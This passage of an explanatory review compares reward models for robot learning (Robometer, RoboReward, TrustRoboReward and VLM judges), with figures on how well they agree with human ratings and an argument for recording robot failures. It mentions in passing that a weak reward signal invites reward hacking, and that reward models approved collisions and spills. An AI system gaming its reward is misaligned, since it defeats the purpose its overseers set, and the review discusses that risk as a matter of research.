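If there are no ties, the figures for real videos mean that the three versions ordered 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The largest gain on these videos came from comparisons built only from successful recordings. On the simulated tasks, adding real failures helped more.

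RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 on the same real videos. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data scored 0.55, so more of Robometer's lead comes from its larger dataset than from its method. RoboReward's five-point scale produces many ties, which may lower its score.

On a physical arm, a policy's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards and to 55% with those of RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. The reward model's output also determined when an episode ended, so episodes often ended early because RoboReward gave the full reward for picking up the wrong object. These tests included no policy trained on a person's rewards, so they don't show how close Robometer comes to human labels.

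### What a correlation of 0.42 allows

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested reward models directly against people in *TrustRoboReward*. They had GPT-5 mini both score and compare the videos in RoboReward's dataset, and found that its scores contradicted its comparisons on 20% of pairs. For example, it might score one video 3 and another 2, but rank the second higher when comparing them.

Their method keeps the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The method replaces the two middle scores with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5. The labels no longer contradict one another, but they may still disagree with people. If GPT-5 mini prefers the wrong video, the method carries the mistake over to the scores, as Wang and colleagues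 acknowledge.

They trained a 4B model on the result and compared its answers with human ratings of 1,000 test examples. The rank correlation was 0.42 for scores and 0.55 for comparisons, against 0.38 and 0.49 for RoboReward 4B. With 1,000 examples, the 0.04 difference for scores could be due to chance. All the models they tested agreed with people more when comparing than when scoring.

By a rough calculation, if the model's scores and the human ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 means the model ranks two random attempts in the same order as a person about 64% of the time. For comparisons with two equally common answers, 0.55 would mean agreement on about 78% of pairs.

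That may be enough to sort a large set of recordings or compare two policies over hundreds of attempts, because random errors average out. It is too weak to decide whether a particular attempt succeeded, and risky as the only reward in training because it leaves a lot of room for reward hacking.

The paper doesn't report how well the human raters agreed with one another. The model's correlation of 0.55 would be close to the best one could expect if two people's ratings correlated at only 0.6, but far below it if they correlated at 0.9.

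Wang and colleagues used their reward model to train a network that generates videos of robots doing tasks, but did not test the reward model on a physical robot. Three annotators preferred the resulting videos to those obtained with RoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons.

### Models in place of raters

GPT-5 mini's comparisons are one example of using a model in place of a human rater. RL-VLM-F (2024) does this for one task at a time. According to *Robometer*, it has a vision-language model compare individual frames and uses the answers as the main training signal for that task's reward model. PrefCLM (2024) combines several language models' judgements of the robot's behaviour. With both methods, the reward model can still learn from comparisons, and collecting thousands of them takes no human rater's time.

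Agreement with human judgement varies widely between models. In Wang and colleagues' test set, people labelled each pair of videos of the same task as a win for one video or a tie. GPT-5 mini matched the human label 82% of the time, and the 4B model trained on GPT-5 mini's labels matched it 83% of the time. Qwen3-VL without further training reached 56% with 4 billion parameters and 53% with 8 billion. RoboReward 4B, which had been trained only to score, reached 58%.

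Some of these video pairs were probably easy to judge, because RoboReward's data includes shortened copies of successful videos. Comparing a complete video with one that stops halfway is easier than comparing two robots' attempts at pouring nuts. Li and colleagues' tests with pictures of a balancing pole measured agreement with a known reward rather than with people.

Combining several models has the same limit as a vote among human raters, and models trained on similar data may well share their mistakes.

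### The case for recording bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models for robots share the mistake of overrating unsafe or careless behaviour, and they blame the training data. Bad text is plentiful and easy to produce, so the training data for a chatbot's reward model includes a lot of it. A robot's failures take time to record and can break things, and researchers usually filter them out because imitation learning needs good examples. A reward model trained on what remains learns the visible signs of progress, such as a hand approaching a lid, but not what separates a careful attempt from a careless one.

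The researchers tested three reward models on *RoboArena* videos. ReWiND was trained on expert demonstrations and altered copies of them. GVL prompts an existing vision-language model, here GPT-5, to analyse the frames and assign rewards. Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels. For every pair of attempts that a human evaluator had scored differently, the researchers checked whether the model's total reward put the two in the same order, which random guessing would do half the time.

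| Task | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72% to 77% |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to middle 60s |
| Using tools | 52% to 62% |

These figures show that the models disagree with people more on harder tasks, but not that the models are too generous, because an overly harsh model could also get the order wrong. Adding up the rewards may also cause some errors, since a slow attempt can collect more reward than a quick one unless the videos are the same length.

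The evidence of overrating comes from individual videos. In one, a robot was told to lift a lid and place it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, yet all three models gave increasing rewards, so a vote among them would have missed the collision. In another, the robot spilled nuts outside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, the prompt also needed a reward for each moment of the failed attempt, and accuracy then rose by about 10%. No one had written these rewards, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept an answer that ranked the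 two attempts the same way the human evaluator had.

The descriptions came from human feedback on the same tasks used in the test. The gain therefore shows that feedback on a task helps the model judge that task, but this feedback requires some of the labelling that a general model is meant to avoid. All the examples were failures, so part of the gain may come from seeing any scored example.

Tian and colleagues answer four objections:

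| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Vision-language models have already seen accidents on the web | Those examples don't show which robot behaviour people would mark down |
| Cameras can't show force, touch or sound | People judge these attempts well without feeling the forces |
| Models should report their uncertainty instead | Without bad examples, nobody can measure how often a model wrongly approves |
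| Engineers should write rules that a program can check | Such rules are hard to extend to the open world, but could work alongside learned rewards |

The reply about cameras is the weakest, because *RoboArena*'s evaluators ran the robots in their own laboratories and could probably hear a collision or see a spill that the cameras missed. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from evaluators observing things that the cameras didn't record.

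The RoboReward and Robometer experiments support part of Tian and colleagues' argument, although they tested neither model. RoboReward's error was highest when its Open X-Embodiment data contained only successes, and Robometer ordered attempts better when its training data included real failures. Robometer also improved greatly with comparisons between successful recordings, which suggests that artificial contrasts can partly substitute for real failures. Tian and colleagues call for more synthetic failures alongside real ones, and for laboratories to release the failures they already record.

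Training on more failed attempts may not be enough to teach a model about carelessness, because an attempt can succeed and still be careless. RoboReward's scoring rules consider only the final state, so a robot that hits the bowl could still score 5 if the lid ends up on the table and the bowl looks undisturbed. *Robometer* acknowledges that its training doesn't cover safety-critical states and suggests adding a separate output trained on safety labels. Labelling damage that isn't obvious on video would require someone who knows the robot.
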